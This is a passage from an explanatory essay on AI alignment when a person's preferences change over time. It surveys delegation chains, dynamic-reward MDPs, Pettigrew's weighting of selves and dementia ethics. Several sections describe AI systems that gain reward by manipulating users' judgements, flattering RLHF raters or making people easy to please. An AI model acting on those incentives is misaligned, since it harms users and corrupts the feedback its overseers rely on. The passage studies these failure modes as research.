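Christiano and colleagues expect this to matter little, because the assistant needs to know very little about what distant people will want. It can be confident that they will want to be alive, free and well supplied, and can leave the rest to them. The researchers also argue that a hostile AI competing for power would have to plan for future copies of itself, which would gather resources for still later copies. An equally capable assistant could reason about a chain of people in the same way.

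In an online discussion of the report, a commenter objected that this argument covers only likely futures. A power-seeking AI doesn't need to predict people in very unlikely futures, but a chain that picks favourites from all possible futures may well pick those. Christiano replied that he would want the delegates to be very similar to the people who will actually exist. That makes them easier to predict, but it also means that Nora can't choose the wisest person the assistant can imagine.

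### Does the chain settle?

Christiano and colleagues write that it is "not at all clear" whether indefinite delegation leads to a good outcome. The process may also never settle on a single outcome.

Suppose Nora is cautious, and the assistant is deciding whether to book her a year abroad. She thinks she has missed a lot by being timid, so she would rather have an adventurous later self decide. Adventurous Nora has had a few disasters and would rather have someone cautious decide. Cautious Nora would rate going 2 and staying 7, while adventurous Nora would rate going 9 and staying 3.

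The chain alternates between cautious and adventurous selves, starting with a cautious one. After 1,000 delegations the last delegate is cautious and Nora stays at home, but one more delegation makes her go. The assistant can't determine from facts about Nora or her options how many delegations to use.

This resembles the game about concerts and restaurants, but the selves aren't competing. Each sincerely thinks the other would judge better, so making them more honest or more generous would not end the cycle.

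Chance removes the dependence on where the chain stops. The assistant can't guarantee who Nora will be tomorrow, so suppose that she gets the kind of delegate she wants nine times out of ten and the other kind otherwise. The probability that the $n$th delegate is adventurous is then

$$p_n=\tfrac12-\tfrac12(-0.8)^n,$$

which is 90% after one step, 18% after two and within a point of 50% after twenty. The assistant could average the ratings of the two equally likely delegates. Going would get 5.5 and staying 5, so it would book the trip. But if adventurous Nora had rated going at 7 instead of 9, the average would favour staying. Christiano and colleagues say that combining the judgements of several possible delegates raises questions that are not straightforward, though they believe they can resolve them.

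Foresight would also end the cycle. If each Nora knew how many steps remained and cared only about who came last, cautious Nora would keep choosing cautious delegates until the final step, when the last of them would choose an adventurous one. She would go abroad however long the chain was. But a chain with one link would give the same verdict, so the extra delegates would add nothing. Under the proposal, each self makes only a local judgement, which avoids this problem but also allows the cycle.

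Other preferences produce other patterns. Suppose boldness runs from 0 to 10 and today's Nora is at 2.

| Whom a Nora with boldness $x$ prefers | Delegates in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her opposite, $10-x$ | 8, 2, 8, 2, … | Cycles |
| A milder correction, $7.5-x/2$ | 6.5, 4.25, 5.375, … | Settles at 5 |
| Someone 1 point bolder, if possible | 3, 4, 5, …, 10, 10 | Runs to the extreme |
| Someone 1 point further from 5, if possible | 1, 0, 0, … | Settles at 0, but would settle at 10 from a start of 8 |

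The second rule is a contraction, like the savings game with a penalty for lying. It halves the distance to 5 at each step, so it converges to 5 from any starting point.

Choosing delegates from the near future also helps. Suppose every Nora prefers her opposite, but can't change by more than 1 point in a day. Starting from 2, the delegates are 3, 4 and 5, and the chain stops there. Starting from 2.5, they are 3.5 and 4.5, and then the chain alternates between 5.5 and 4.5. The verdict still flips, but only on questions that divide two fairly similar people. This works when there are intermediate versions of Nora. If one Nora has converted to a religion and the other hasn't, there may be no halfway delegate.

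Small steps don't prevent drift. Under the third rule, every Nora approves of the next, yet today's Nora might be horrified by the one at 10. A reader of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, an essay on how value-finding processes go wrong, described a similar problem within one life, where someone can keep improving her situation one change at a time, then find the result worse than where she began.

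### Coming to rest too early

*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, argues that even a chain that settles may settle on the wrong values. Suppose someone revises her moral views until they are consistent and she no longer wants to change them. This test for stopping is self-referential because it checks only whether her views are acceptable by their own standards. The process starts from her original values but does not use them to judge the result.

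A delegation chain similarly settles when it reaches a person who would choose someone just like herself as the next judge. Bob the conspiracy theorist easily meets this condition, because he would trust another conspiracy theorist more than anyone else.

Armstrong adds that errors tend to make such a process stop too soon. His example is someone trying to reconcile a belief in preserving human cultures with a belief in individual freedom. Balancing the two is hard. If she drops one at any point, the task becomes much easier, and she no longer has a reason to bring that value back.

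Even a tiny error rate then adds up. Suppose Nora delegates once a day, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that the next delegate stops caring about her old friends. The chance that this has happened is 31% after a year and 97% after ten years. If delegates recovered the value as easily as they lost it, the long-run chance that a delegate lacks it would be 50%. A longer chain gives Nora's delegates more time to think, but it also makes them more likely to lose one of her values permanently.

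Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy: reduce the errors, specify the right values in advance, stay close to the starting point, or identify the features of bad resting points and avoid them. Nora could try the last by accepting only a final delegate who still cares about everything on a list she writes today. That would protect her friendships, but also any prejudice she mistook for a value. One reader suggested a looser rule, that revisions may make a person's morality more consistent but not less complex, and Armstrong said he had proposed something similar. Another reader doubted that anyone can usefully distinguish gaining consistency from losing complexity. If someone who had a different moral rule for each race adopts one rule for everybody, some people might call her morality more consistent, but it has also become less complex.

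Some readers doubted that values should ever settle. Societies' values have kept changing with their circumstances, so it might be better to ask what makes a process of change good than to look for its end. A delegation chain could partly accommodate this, since Christiano and colleagues say that in reality each delegate would help choose what should happen as well as who judges next. But the assistant must still act today, and if the delegates disagree, it needs some way to decide between them.

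A critic in another online discussion thought that such a process could not define human values, because people can already describe ways it might fail. A defender replied that the people inside the process could also think of those failures and take precautions. The critic answered that they might think of them too late, after altering themselves.

### Delegates who would change their own past

Some later delegates will find themselves in trouble. Christiano and colleagues imagine one who learns that the AI has no way to get food for the night and wishes it had made a different decision earlier. The assistant needs to know about her wish today, while it can still decide differently, so the wish can affect the present person's life even though the delegate may never exist.

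The commenter asked how anyone would get that advice from the last delegate, who has her own life to think about. One could copy her, put the copy in a virtual room and explain today's situation to the copy. But the copy would know that she was not in the real world, which was also a problem with the 2012 version.

Christiano replied that each delegate should say only what she wants her own future to look like, much as if she were giving her assistant its next instructions, and should not be asked about today. If the assistant could not bring that future about, it would "back up" and consider a different one.

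For example, suppose the assistant could spend Nora's savings on a house in January or keep the money. It predicts that, either way, she will want to take a year off in June to study music, which she can afford only if it keeps the money. So it keeps the money. The June Nora who has the house never has to judge whether buying it was a mistake. She just asks for a year off, unaware that the assistant will use her request to decide in January not to buy the house, so that this version of her never exists.

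Christiano conceded that this can't fully work. A delegate may become wise enough to see that something in her past was bad, but if she is thinking only of her own life, she may not want to report it, because the assistant would then "unwind" her world. Suppose the Nora who has the house in June has fallen in love with a neighbour. She believes buying the house was a mistake, and she would still like the year off. But she knows that asking for it could mean she never met him, so she says she is content. The assistant predicts in January that she will say so, and buys the house.

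This is strategic evaluation again, and the earlier self bears the cost. Christiano wrote that it was "not really clear how to handle that."

He distinguished two kinds of regret. A delegate may regret how she and her predecessors thought things through early on, which he considered a problem for any approach. She may also dislike something the AI did early on but keep quiet to protect her own existence, which is a problem more particular to the chain. In the worst case, every delegate would look for signs that a future was her own and prefer it for that reason. No one would then send the assistant back to make better preparations, so it would have no incentive to gather resources for them.

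Telling the delegates less becomes a less reliable safeguard as the chain gets better at choosing judges. Christiano hoped the delegates wouldn't know whether the assistant was about to back up. But the chain is supposed to lead to wiser people, and a wise delegate who knows how her assistant makes decisions can work out what a complaint would do.

Christiano saw no way to restore the incentive without giving up decoupled feedback, in which the person judging a future is not one of the people it produced. He thought many other approaches had worse versions of the problem, because evaluators asked to compare their own world with alternatives might always favour their own.

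### The paperclip advertisement

So far, the delegates have known what happened to them, but some influences leave no trace they would recognise. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible designs a ten-second advertisement. Someone watches it, and five years later she decides after careful thought that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them.

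In Nora's case, each self between the advertisement and the paperclips may see nothing wrong with the next. She has eaten, nobody has threatened her, and as far as she can tell, she has been thinking for herself. The last delegate then rates the paperclip life highly, so the assistant has no reason to warn Nora about the advertisement, and it has a reason to show it to her if it would be rewarded for doing so on the basis of the same rating.

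A person makes a *foresight evaluation* of an action before its consequences happen and a *hindsight evaluation* after living through them. In five years, Nora will know far more about what the advertisement led to, but the advertisement will also have shaped her standards. If the assistant optimizes for her hindsight evaluation, it can succeed either by giving her a good life or by making her easy to please. If she evaluates the predicted paperclip life beforehand, she can reject it by her current standards.

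Christiano and colleagues want to use what Nora will learn over five years without rewarding anyone who manipulates her. Their idea assumes that manipulation is rare unless someone arranges it. Today's Nora doesn't much care which advertisement she sees, so many futures that differ only in the advertisement look equally good to her. In nearly all of them, her later self thinks a life of paperclips would be a bad idea.

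They don't give a formula, and they say that making the idea precise involves many complications. A simple version would let $W$ be the set of futures that look equally good to Nora today and $u_w(o)$ be the rating that her later self in future $w$ would give to outcome $o$. The assistant would then score the outcome by the average,

$$S(o)=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}u_w(o).$$

If 99 of 100 later Noras rate the paperclip life at 1 and the one who saw the marketer's advertisement rates it at 10, averaging their ratings gives it a score of 1.09 instead of 10. This limits the advertisement's effect even if nobody understands how it works or notices that it was manipulative.

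### Where averaging fails

The average is useful only if the assistant considers what the marketer could have done differently, as well as its own possible actions. If it considers only its own actions, the marketer may show Nora the same advertisement in every future, and all 100 later Noras will love paperclips. Christiano and colleagues hope that an assistant as capable as the marketer could consider both, but they call this plausible rather than certain. An assistant unaware that the marketer existed would not protect Nora.

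This is harder with two marketers, because if one fails to convert Nora, the other succeeds. Varying one marketer's choice while keeping the other's fixed therefore makes no difference to what she ends up wanting. Christiano proposed varying all the decisions together. If each marketer has 100 possible advertisements, one of which would convert her, she becomes a paperclip enthusiast in only about 2% of the combinations. But he didn't know whether an AI could answer such counterfactual questions realistically, and he didn't think it far-fetched that many manipulators would want to push people in the same direction.

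The assistant itself might manipulate people, since making future people delighted with what they have could be much easier than earning money for them in a competitive economy. Averaging over advertisements doesn't address this, so Christiano and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which people in one future judge another by asking today's AI what it predicts will happen there. They concede that this brings serious complications, especially because the people judging may have different preferences from anyone who lives in the future they judge.

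Averaging can also go wrong without any manipulation. Suppose people can reason properly only in roughly the air they are used to, and other mixtures of gases slowly drive them mad in ways an outsider wouldn't notice. If the assistant considers 100 mixtures and 95 have this effect, most later Noras will be mad. The average will then mostly reflect their evaluations, and the sane Noras will be outliers, as the paperclip enthusiast was.

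Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the assistant depart from the average in favour of the conditions most similar to those in which humans have lived. They warn against favouring whatever would happen by default, because the default may already include manipulation by other people. But humans did not evolve with personal assistants, so it is harder to say which of Nora's possible years with one counts as normal.

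Good influences are the most troublesome case for averaging. The commenter asked why it wouldn't filter out a friend's good argument along with the advertisement, and Christiano agreed that it would. If all works well, averaging removes anything in the environment that would significantly change Nora's values, unless she specifically wants it. Suppose that in one future out of 100, a friend persuades her with excellent reasons that she has been treating her sister badly. The average gives the persuaded Nora the same 1% weight as the paperclip enthusiast.

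So averaging discounts both correction and manipulation when they are rare, without distinguishing between them. Nora can say in advance that she wants to hear her friend's arguments, but Christiano said that if she can't tell whether the friend is helping or manipulating her, this method won't help her find out. She could think alone until she was wise enough to judge, listen only to people she already trusted, or commit early to avoiding powerful AI advisers.

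### When foresight defers to hindsight

Judging in advance doesn't help if the judge relies on the opinions of the people she is judging. The paperclip life is easy to reject because it looks absurd to anyone who hasn't seen the advertisement. A realistic future may contain technologies, customs and ideas that mean nothing to Nora. If she can't tell whether its people are happy because life is good or because someone has changed what they want, she may rank futures by how happy people seem. Her ranking would then reward the same manipulation as asking them afterwards.

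An online analysis of the report described a second way for this to happen. Suppose that instead of camera pictures, the assistant shows Nora predictions of the reports that people in each future would write about their lives. If a manipulated person would write a glowing report, that is what Nora will read. If she sees nothing else, her own judgement contributes nothing. Showing her more basic facts, such as whether people eat normal food and breathe normal air, leaves less room for manipulation, but she learns less from them about whether those people's lives are good.

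Christiano defended delegation chains against the objection that they have this fault at every link, since each self defers to a later one. He argued that each self judges only a short way ahead, where she still understands what she sees. Someone today may be unable to tell whether her 2030 self is doing well, so she leaves that judgement to her 2029 self, having relied on her 2028 self to check that 2029 was going well. He called the process "a bit scary" but not really worse than how people already steer their own lives one year at a time.

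That helps with a future that is strange only because many ordinary changes have added up. It doesn't help with the advertisement, which would pass every yearly check. So the chain needs averaging, or something like it, to protect each link, and it then has the same problem with good arguments that averaging has.

Christiano also disagreed with the analysis about how hard the yearly checks would be. According to the analysis, people would need strong AI help to understand the futures they were comparing, and would otherwise fall back on hindsight. Christiano thought the checks would be very similar to the decisions people already make about what to do tomorrow. In the easy case, people's reasoning wouldn't have to improve as fast as AI does, because their own AI would protect them while they took their time.

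People would decide in advance which influences they wanted, and the AI would keep out the rest. He did not expect them to recognise manipulation, and he had little confidence that they would choose well. He also acknowledged that people develop their views partly through social life, where they compete to influence one another. Nora would surely allow her friends to influence her. But if a friend's own assistant has helped work out what would persuade her, she may be letting in the influence she meant to keep out.

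## Whose evaluations should count when the selves disagree?

Nora's selves can choose their own judge through a delegation chain, but the chain may cycle, and the developer must still give the assistant an objective to maximise. The obvious candidates are the ratings of the first self, the last self or whichever self is present. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives in a single model.

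### A model in which the evaluator can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a *Markov decision process*. An agent finds the world in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, and the rule for rewards never changes. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}\rangle.$$

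- $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, such as whether Nora has a free evening.
- $\Theta$ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as tastes, beliefs and moods.
- $A$ is the set of actions the AI can take.
- $T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the world from $s$ to $s'$ and the person from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.
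- $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the reward that the person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to that change in the world.

Each $\theta$ is a possible self. $T$ covers both the world and the person, so an action can change who is evaluating. The subscript on $R$ allows two selves to value the same event differently, even one that neither lived through. If the assistant cancels a dinner so that Nora can practise, January Nora might rate this at 5 and December Nora at −3, regardless of the month in which the dinner is cancelled.

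The developer could instead include Nora's cognitive state in the state of the world and keep a single reward function. Each event would then have only one reward, most naturally from the self who was present, so the developer would have decided, without noticing, whose evaluation counts.

In some DR-MDPs, one policy is best by the standards of every self the person could become. Carroll and colleagues call DR-MDPs without such a policy *normatively ambiguous*. In these, the developer has to choose a function $U(\xi)$ that scores a whole history $\xi$ of states, selves and actions, and this choice determines whose ratings count.

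### Eight objectives

In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Her two selves rate these actions as follows.

| | Do nothing | Nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Diana starts out tired and the trainer acts three times. The eight objectives then score its two simplest policies like this.

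| Objective | Whose ratings count | Never nudge | Always nudge | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the self present | 30 | 100 | Nudge |
| Final reward | The last self, for every step | 30 | 300 | Nudge |
| Initial reward | The first self, for every step | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Natural-shifts reward | At each step, the self she would have been without the AI | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
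| Constrained real-time reward | The self present, but the AI may not alter how she changes | 30 | Not allowed | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The self present, for the next step only | 10 | −100 | Do nothing while she is tired |
| Privileged reward | One self whom the developer chooses | 30 if tired, −300 if energised | −300 if tired, 300 if energised | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self, compared with having no AI | Allowed | Not allowed | Do nothing |

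*Real-time reward* scores each moment by the judgment of the person living through it, which seems fair but lets a system gain by changing that person's judgment. Tired Diana rates the trainer's first nudge at −100, and energised Diana rates the next two at 100 each, so the trainer gains by energising her. Influence can earn more reward even when every self prefers inaction. In another example, a person in her original state rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced she rates them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, whereas influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to this objective.

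*Final reward* relies on the idea that people judge best in retrospect. It also ignores every objection the person made before she changed. The trainer would nudge Diana even if it could act only once, because she would rate the nudge 100 afterwards. Ordinary RLHF resembles this objective if a rater's opinion forms while she reads an answer, since the answer may have flattered or misled her by the time she rates it.

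Under *initial reward*, the AI gains nothing from later selves' approval, so it has no reason to manipulate them to get it, but it can lock a person into the preferences they started with. If Diana had started out energised, the trainer would keep nudging her indefinitely, however much she objected on a tired day. A therapy chatbot with this objective might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that its user endorsed at the start.

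It can also change a person into someone quite unlike the initial self. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates being one and rates every further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

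*Natural-shifts reward* avoids lock-in by using the values the person would have developed without the AI, but the AI then no longer aims to help her develop better ones. It also doesn't help Derek. He would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the AI still makes him a poet.

*Constrained real-time reward* does save him, because it forbids any policy that alters how the person's cognitive state develops. But people go to tutors and therapists to be changed, so an AI with this objective could do neither job.

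*Myopic reward* removes any incentive to change someone now to get higher ratings later. But the AI loses the ability to plan, and it may still do harm within a single step. For example, a reader may rate clickbait above real news today and be disillusioned tomorrow. A system can also be less myopic than it looks. If a recommender picks each video by its predicted effect on the whole session's viewing time, and its developers keep retraining it on the results, it converges to the best long-term policy for viewing time, provided its predictions are accurate enough.

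*Privileged reward* works well only if the developer chooses the right self. If the developer chose the ambitious Derek, Derek would still end up an unhappy poet. The developer could instead choose an idealised self, better informed than the person will ever be, but someone would then have to work out what that self would say.

*ParetoUD* is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Call a policy $\pi$ *unambiguously desirable* if every possible self expects at least as much from it as from an AI that does nothing:

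$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta.$$

The AI must choose a policy that meets this condition, and it may not choose one if another qualifying policy would make some self better off and none worse off. This permits some influence. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. All Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But a single dissenting self can veto a policy, and Diana's tired self vetoes every nudge.

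Carroll and colleagues applied all eight objectives to five toy examples and judged whether each result was desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never produced a result they judged undesirable. This was mostly because the AI system did nothing, in all five examples under constrained real-time reward and in four under ParetoUD.

### The same numbers with a different story

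Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's, and the two models differ only in their labels. "Tired" in Diana's model corresponds to "natural" in Bob's, "energised" to "conspiracy theorist", and "nudge" to "show him conspiracy theories". Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might be glad if it got Diana off the sofa. No objective that uses only the five parts of the model can produce both results.

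The comparison shows that the eight formulas have faults, and also that a developer who knew exactly how every self would rate everything and how each action would change the person might still not know what the AI should do. The developer would also need a view about which changes are legitimate.

The argument depends on moral intuitions about the examples. Someone who thinks that only satisfaction at the time matters could accept that Bob is better off as a contented conspiracy theorist. A richer model might also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. In a DR-MDP, Bob can't directly rate the way he changed. If he could, he might object to being deceived, whereas Diana doesn't object to being encouraged. Toy examples can show that an objective sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail with real users.

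Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which self's wishes count, and an AI might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

Later work has mostly tried to add the missing moral judgement. *Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and that influence is normal and unavoidable. It proposes that the AI maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, within limits on how the AI may change her. One limit caps the total conflict over time between her short-term wants and her deeper values. Another caps how much her final self would regret the whole course of events.

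The second limit has the same weakness as final reward, since Bob the conspiracy theorist regrets nothing. He would have to be protected by other limits, on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, and someone must decide how strict those should be. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* moves the question from one user to a population. In a population, how closely an AI follows people's values interacts with changes in their environment and with differences between individuals.

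### Weighing past, present and future selves

Philosophers have asked the same question about people who choose for themselves. Pettigrew (2018) begins *Choosing for Changing Selves* with his long indecision about adopting a child. At the time, he didn't value time with a child above time with friends, but he thought parenthood might change that. He considers three existing solutions before offering his own.

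The *Unchanging Utility Solution* denies that a person's basic values change. Suppose Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays in another £50 now. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. One can say that Erik values enjoyment throughout his life and will enjoy roller coasters less when he is older. Blandine's change is harder to explain this way. She spent years wanting to be a musician because she prized the emotional side of life, but she now wants to study particle physics and no longer values that side of life at all.

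The *Utility of Utility Solution* appeals to which values a person would like to have. Giang, for instance, values only seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, so an assistant could help him change without overriding him. But this doesn't settle the dispute if the selves also disagree about which values to have, as when one self wants to change and the next wants to change back. Bob's selves would disagree in this way too, since he would hate to become a conspiracy theorist but would also hate to stop being one if he did.

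According to the *One True Utility Solution*, there is a correct set of values, so a change of values is either a discovery or a mistake. Pettigrew finds this kind of objectivism implausibly strong.

His own *Aggregate Utility Solution* gives each self a weight $w_i$ and values an outcome $o$ at the weighted average of the selves' utilities:

$$U(o)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(o),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

Consider Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation work suits her present values. Police work would frustrate her now, but it would probably teach her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation work does today. Suppose conservation work is worth 7 to her now and later, while police work is worth 3 by her present values and 8 by the values she would acquire. If her later self gets weight $w$ and her present self gets $1-w$,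 police work scores $3+5w$ and conservation work scores 7, so she should join the police only if $w$ is above 0.8.

Much therefore depends on the weights, and about a third of the book covers how to set them. One might give less weight to selves who have less in common with the present one. This would keep a later self who has little in common with Bob from outvoting him. But it would also discount Nora's later self if years of honest study had changed her just as much.

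The utilities also need a common scale. Diana's unscaled ratings add up to −90 for doing nothing and 0 for a nudge. The *Zero-One Rule*, one of the methods Pettigrew examines, rescales each self's utilities so that her worst option is 0 and her best is 1. The two actions then tie if the selves have equal weight.

Weights can also change along with the person who sets them. Carroll and colleagues point out that even reasonable weights may lead to inconsistent plans if she resets them at every decision. Pettigrew argues that a person isn't irrational just because others can exploit her shifting preferences. This may reassure Nora about her own rationality, but she would still worry about an assistant that controlled her bank account and could exploit those shifts.

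The economics paper *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats a person's successive selves as separate individuals whose preferences someone has to combine. A person's choices also never reveal how much she cares about her past, because she can't change it. For her selves to agree completely, they would need an odd attitude toward the past. If today's Nora gives tomorrow half the weight of today, tomorrow's Nora agrees only if she gives yesterday twice as much weight as her own day, and the day before that four times as much.

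As a benchmark, the paper assumes that selves don't care about the past. This assumption can change the result in Nora's game of evaluations. Suppose filling in the claim form causes her 7 units of annoyance and the refund is still worth 8. If her last self ignores the past, her three selves value the task at +0.5, −3 and +8, and the total of +5.5 favours doing it. If her last self counts the remembered annoyance in full, the +8 becomes +1, and the total of −1.5 is against doing it.

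### Only present values, or the latest ones?

One could give authority to a single point of view instead of averaging the selves. Parfit discussed a *present-aim theory*, on which a rational person acts on her current aims and gives no special weight to her future ones. According to Carroll and colleagues, he thought one point in its favour was that people can evaluate their lives only from a particular moment, not from outside time.

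An assistant that followed this theory would act on whatever wishes Nora had at the time, which is a problem if she asks it to bind her later self. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension to charity, though he knows that by retirement he will want the money to go to his children. On this theory, he should sign now, but at retirement he should get out of the contract if he can, because his aims will have changed. The theory covers what Fernando should do at each time, but not whether an assistant serving him at both times should enforce the contract.

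The opposite view gives authority to later selves because they know more. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterwards *as judged by themselves*. Pettigrew later objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing what people want, and suggested requiring their agreement both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues describe their condition of unambiguous desirability as a more general version of Pettigrew's requirement.

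Later approval can mislead even when nobody has manipulated or misinformed anyone. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the child won't face this risk. She now thinks it would be far better to wait, but if she doesn't, she will love the child she has and prefer that child to any other. She can correctly predict that she would be glad she hadn't waited, but that seems a poor reason to become pregnant now.

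Approval also doesn't show how it came about. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes this point about the selves of AI systems by comparing two cases. In one, a system completes a project and then changes its goals with good information. In the other, a system's project fails and somebody then erases its objection. Both systems may later approve of what happened. The paper suggests having both the later state and a preserved copy of the earlier state evaluate the same outcomes. Developers can't preserve a copy of January Nora, but they can keep a record of what she said and compare it with what December Nora says.

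Comparing a person's earlier and later evaluations would reveal a disagreement but not which self was better informed. Some of the disagreement might not reflect a change in values, since Keswani and colleagues found that people often change their answer to an identical question.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI can't identify the best option in *transformative choices*, where a person can't know beforehand, even in principle, which option has the highest expected value. The data that the AI would need do not exist. If he is right, even a very good AI couldn't tell Nora in advance which values she would be happiest with. He also repeats a warning about preference predictions in general: a system can make them more accurate by changing people to fit. If a streaming service keeps recommending films that a viewer only half enjoys, she may come to like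 them because she has seen so many.

### Past wishes in dementia

Families and doctors already face this question when someone has dementia. Andrew Franklin-Hall discusses two cases in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024). Mr Amato, who once thought privacy essential to a dignified life, now walks half-dressed around his care home and doesn't mind. Ms Bell, who used to care greatly about keeping heirlooms in the family, now delights in giving them to neighbours.

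According to what Franklin-Hall calls the *Presentist Model*, a person's former values have no bearing on what is good for them now. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser similarly argues that patients' interests depend on their present capacities, and that it is nonsense to say privacy matters to someone who can no longer register it.

Under the *Status Model*, a person's present outlook has sole authority as long as she can still form attitudes of the right kind. Her former values count only once she no longer can. The model's defenders disagree about which capacity she needs. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin required a sense of one's life as a whole, which many people lose fairly early in the illness. Agnieszka Jaworska at first required only the ability to value particular things and give some reason for them, and later only the capacity to care about something. Ms Bell's present wishes prevail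 for longer under a less demanding requirement.

Franklin-Hall thinks neither outlook needs to have sole authority. Under his *Revision Model*, the standing of a former value depends on whether the person can still understand what it was and why she held it. If she understands it but no longer holds it, she has revised it. If she can no longer understand it, it remains her "last authentic verdict about the matter", though her present wishes still count on simpler things. So if Ms Bell has forgotten why the heirlooms mattered, keeping them in the family may still be in her interest, and so may the pleasure of giving things away. The model covers only what is good for Ms Bell, which is not everything her daughter should take into account.

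The Revision Model lets a developer ask whether the later self can still follow the earlier self's reasons, which is more useful than asking which self came later. In December, Nora remembers why she wanted ten hours of practice a week in January, so her preference for two hours is a revision, and the January wish loses its authority. If instead Nora is drunk when she tells the assistant to sell the cello, and can't follow her own earlier reasons, the earlier wish stands. But the test doesn't protect Bob, who may be able to explain his old opinions in detail and say why he now finds them naive. It detects a lost capacity for reflection, but a skilled manipulator can leave that capacity intact and control what the person has to reflect on.

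### Is there a correct objective if the evaluations never settle?

All these positions depend on the AI finding out what each self values, which it may not be able to do when the selves evaluate strategically. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues briefly consider what happens if Bob's two selves can choose their ratings. If the AI maximises real-time reward over three steps, pushing Bob every time scores 100 (−100 for the first push and 100 for each of the other two), and leaving him alone scores 30. The original Bob can prevent the pushes by rating the first one −171, which lowers their total to 29. But the AI can predict that the conspiracy theorist would then claim 101 for each later push, which raises the total to 31. The original Bob then lowers his rating to −173, and so on without end.

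One response is that the escalation changes only what Bob reports. On this view, there is still a fact about what Bob values, and the AI's task is to find it.

The savings game partly supports this, since the selves' ideals stay at 4 and 6 however far their reports escalate. When lying carries a penalty, a developer who knew its size could infer the ideals from the reports. But the two ideals don't determine how much Nora should save unless one of the selves is wrong about what is good for her.

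There might still be a deeper fact about what the person as a whole values. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to find it and think neither is practical. The AI could correct for her inconsistencies, but other researchers have shown that it can't, in general, tell a person's biases from her values by her behaviour alone. Or someone could put her in a state in which she would make no mistakes, but on one philosophical account this would require her to be omniscient. So even if such a fact exists, a developer can't use it to settle a dispute between the selves.

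A second response makes the equilibrium the objective. Like a negotiated settlement, this is appealing because no self can gain by changing only her own evaluation and no outsider has to judge between the selves.

But some games have no equilibrium, and in others the equilibrium may depend on things unrelated to Nora's values, such as the highest number that the form for her cello practice accepts. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. With a very small cost of lying, each self in the savings game loses 25, although each would lose only 1 if both were honest.

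Having several equilibria causes the most serious trouble. Suppose the assistant books a weekly evening class only if April Nora and October Nora name the same one. Choir is worth 3 to April Nora and 1 to October Nora, climbing is worth 1 and 3, and booking no class is worth 0 to both.

If both say "choir", neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both say "climbing". In a third equilibrium, each names her favourite with probability ¾, so they agree only three times in eight and each expects 0.75. If every equilibrium counts as correct, the assistant would be correct to book choir, to book climbing, or to book nothing most weeks.

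Both selves would reject the third equilibrium, since each does better under either of the others. Nothing in the game determines whether the outcome is choir or climbing. In practice, it might depend on which class the form listed first. An assistant that designed the form could therefore choose the equilibrium, and Nora would afterwards evaluate that choice as correct.

Even when no self acts strategically, the same problem arises if one looks for a choice that the resulting self will endorse. Deborah has two such choices, because she will prefer whichever child she has. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, has none. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise until the novel no longer meets them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

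A developer could repair the second answer by choosing the equilibrium with the highest total or the most equal one, or by alternating between equilibria. But each of these is a rule for combining the selves' interests, and that rule, rather than the equilibrium, then settles the disagreement. This leads to the third answer, that no objective is correct until someone has chosen such a rule.

The third answer fits the evidence best, but someone has to choose the rule, and the selves will disagree about that too. If Nora's cello plan is a weighted average of ten hours and two, January Nora will want all the weight on ten, and December Nora will want it all on two. Letting each of them revise the weights would recreate the original conflict.

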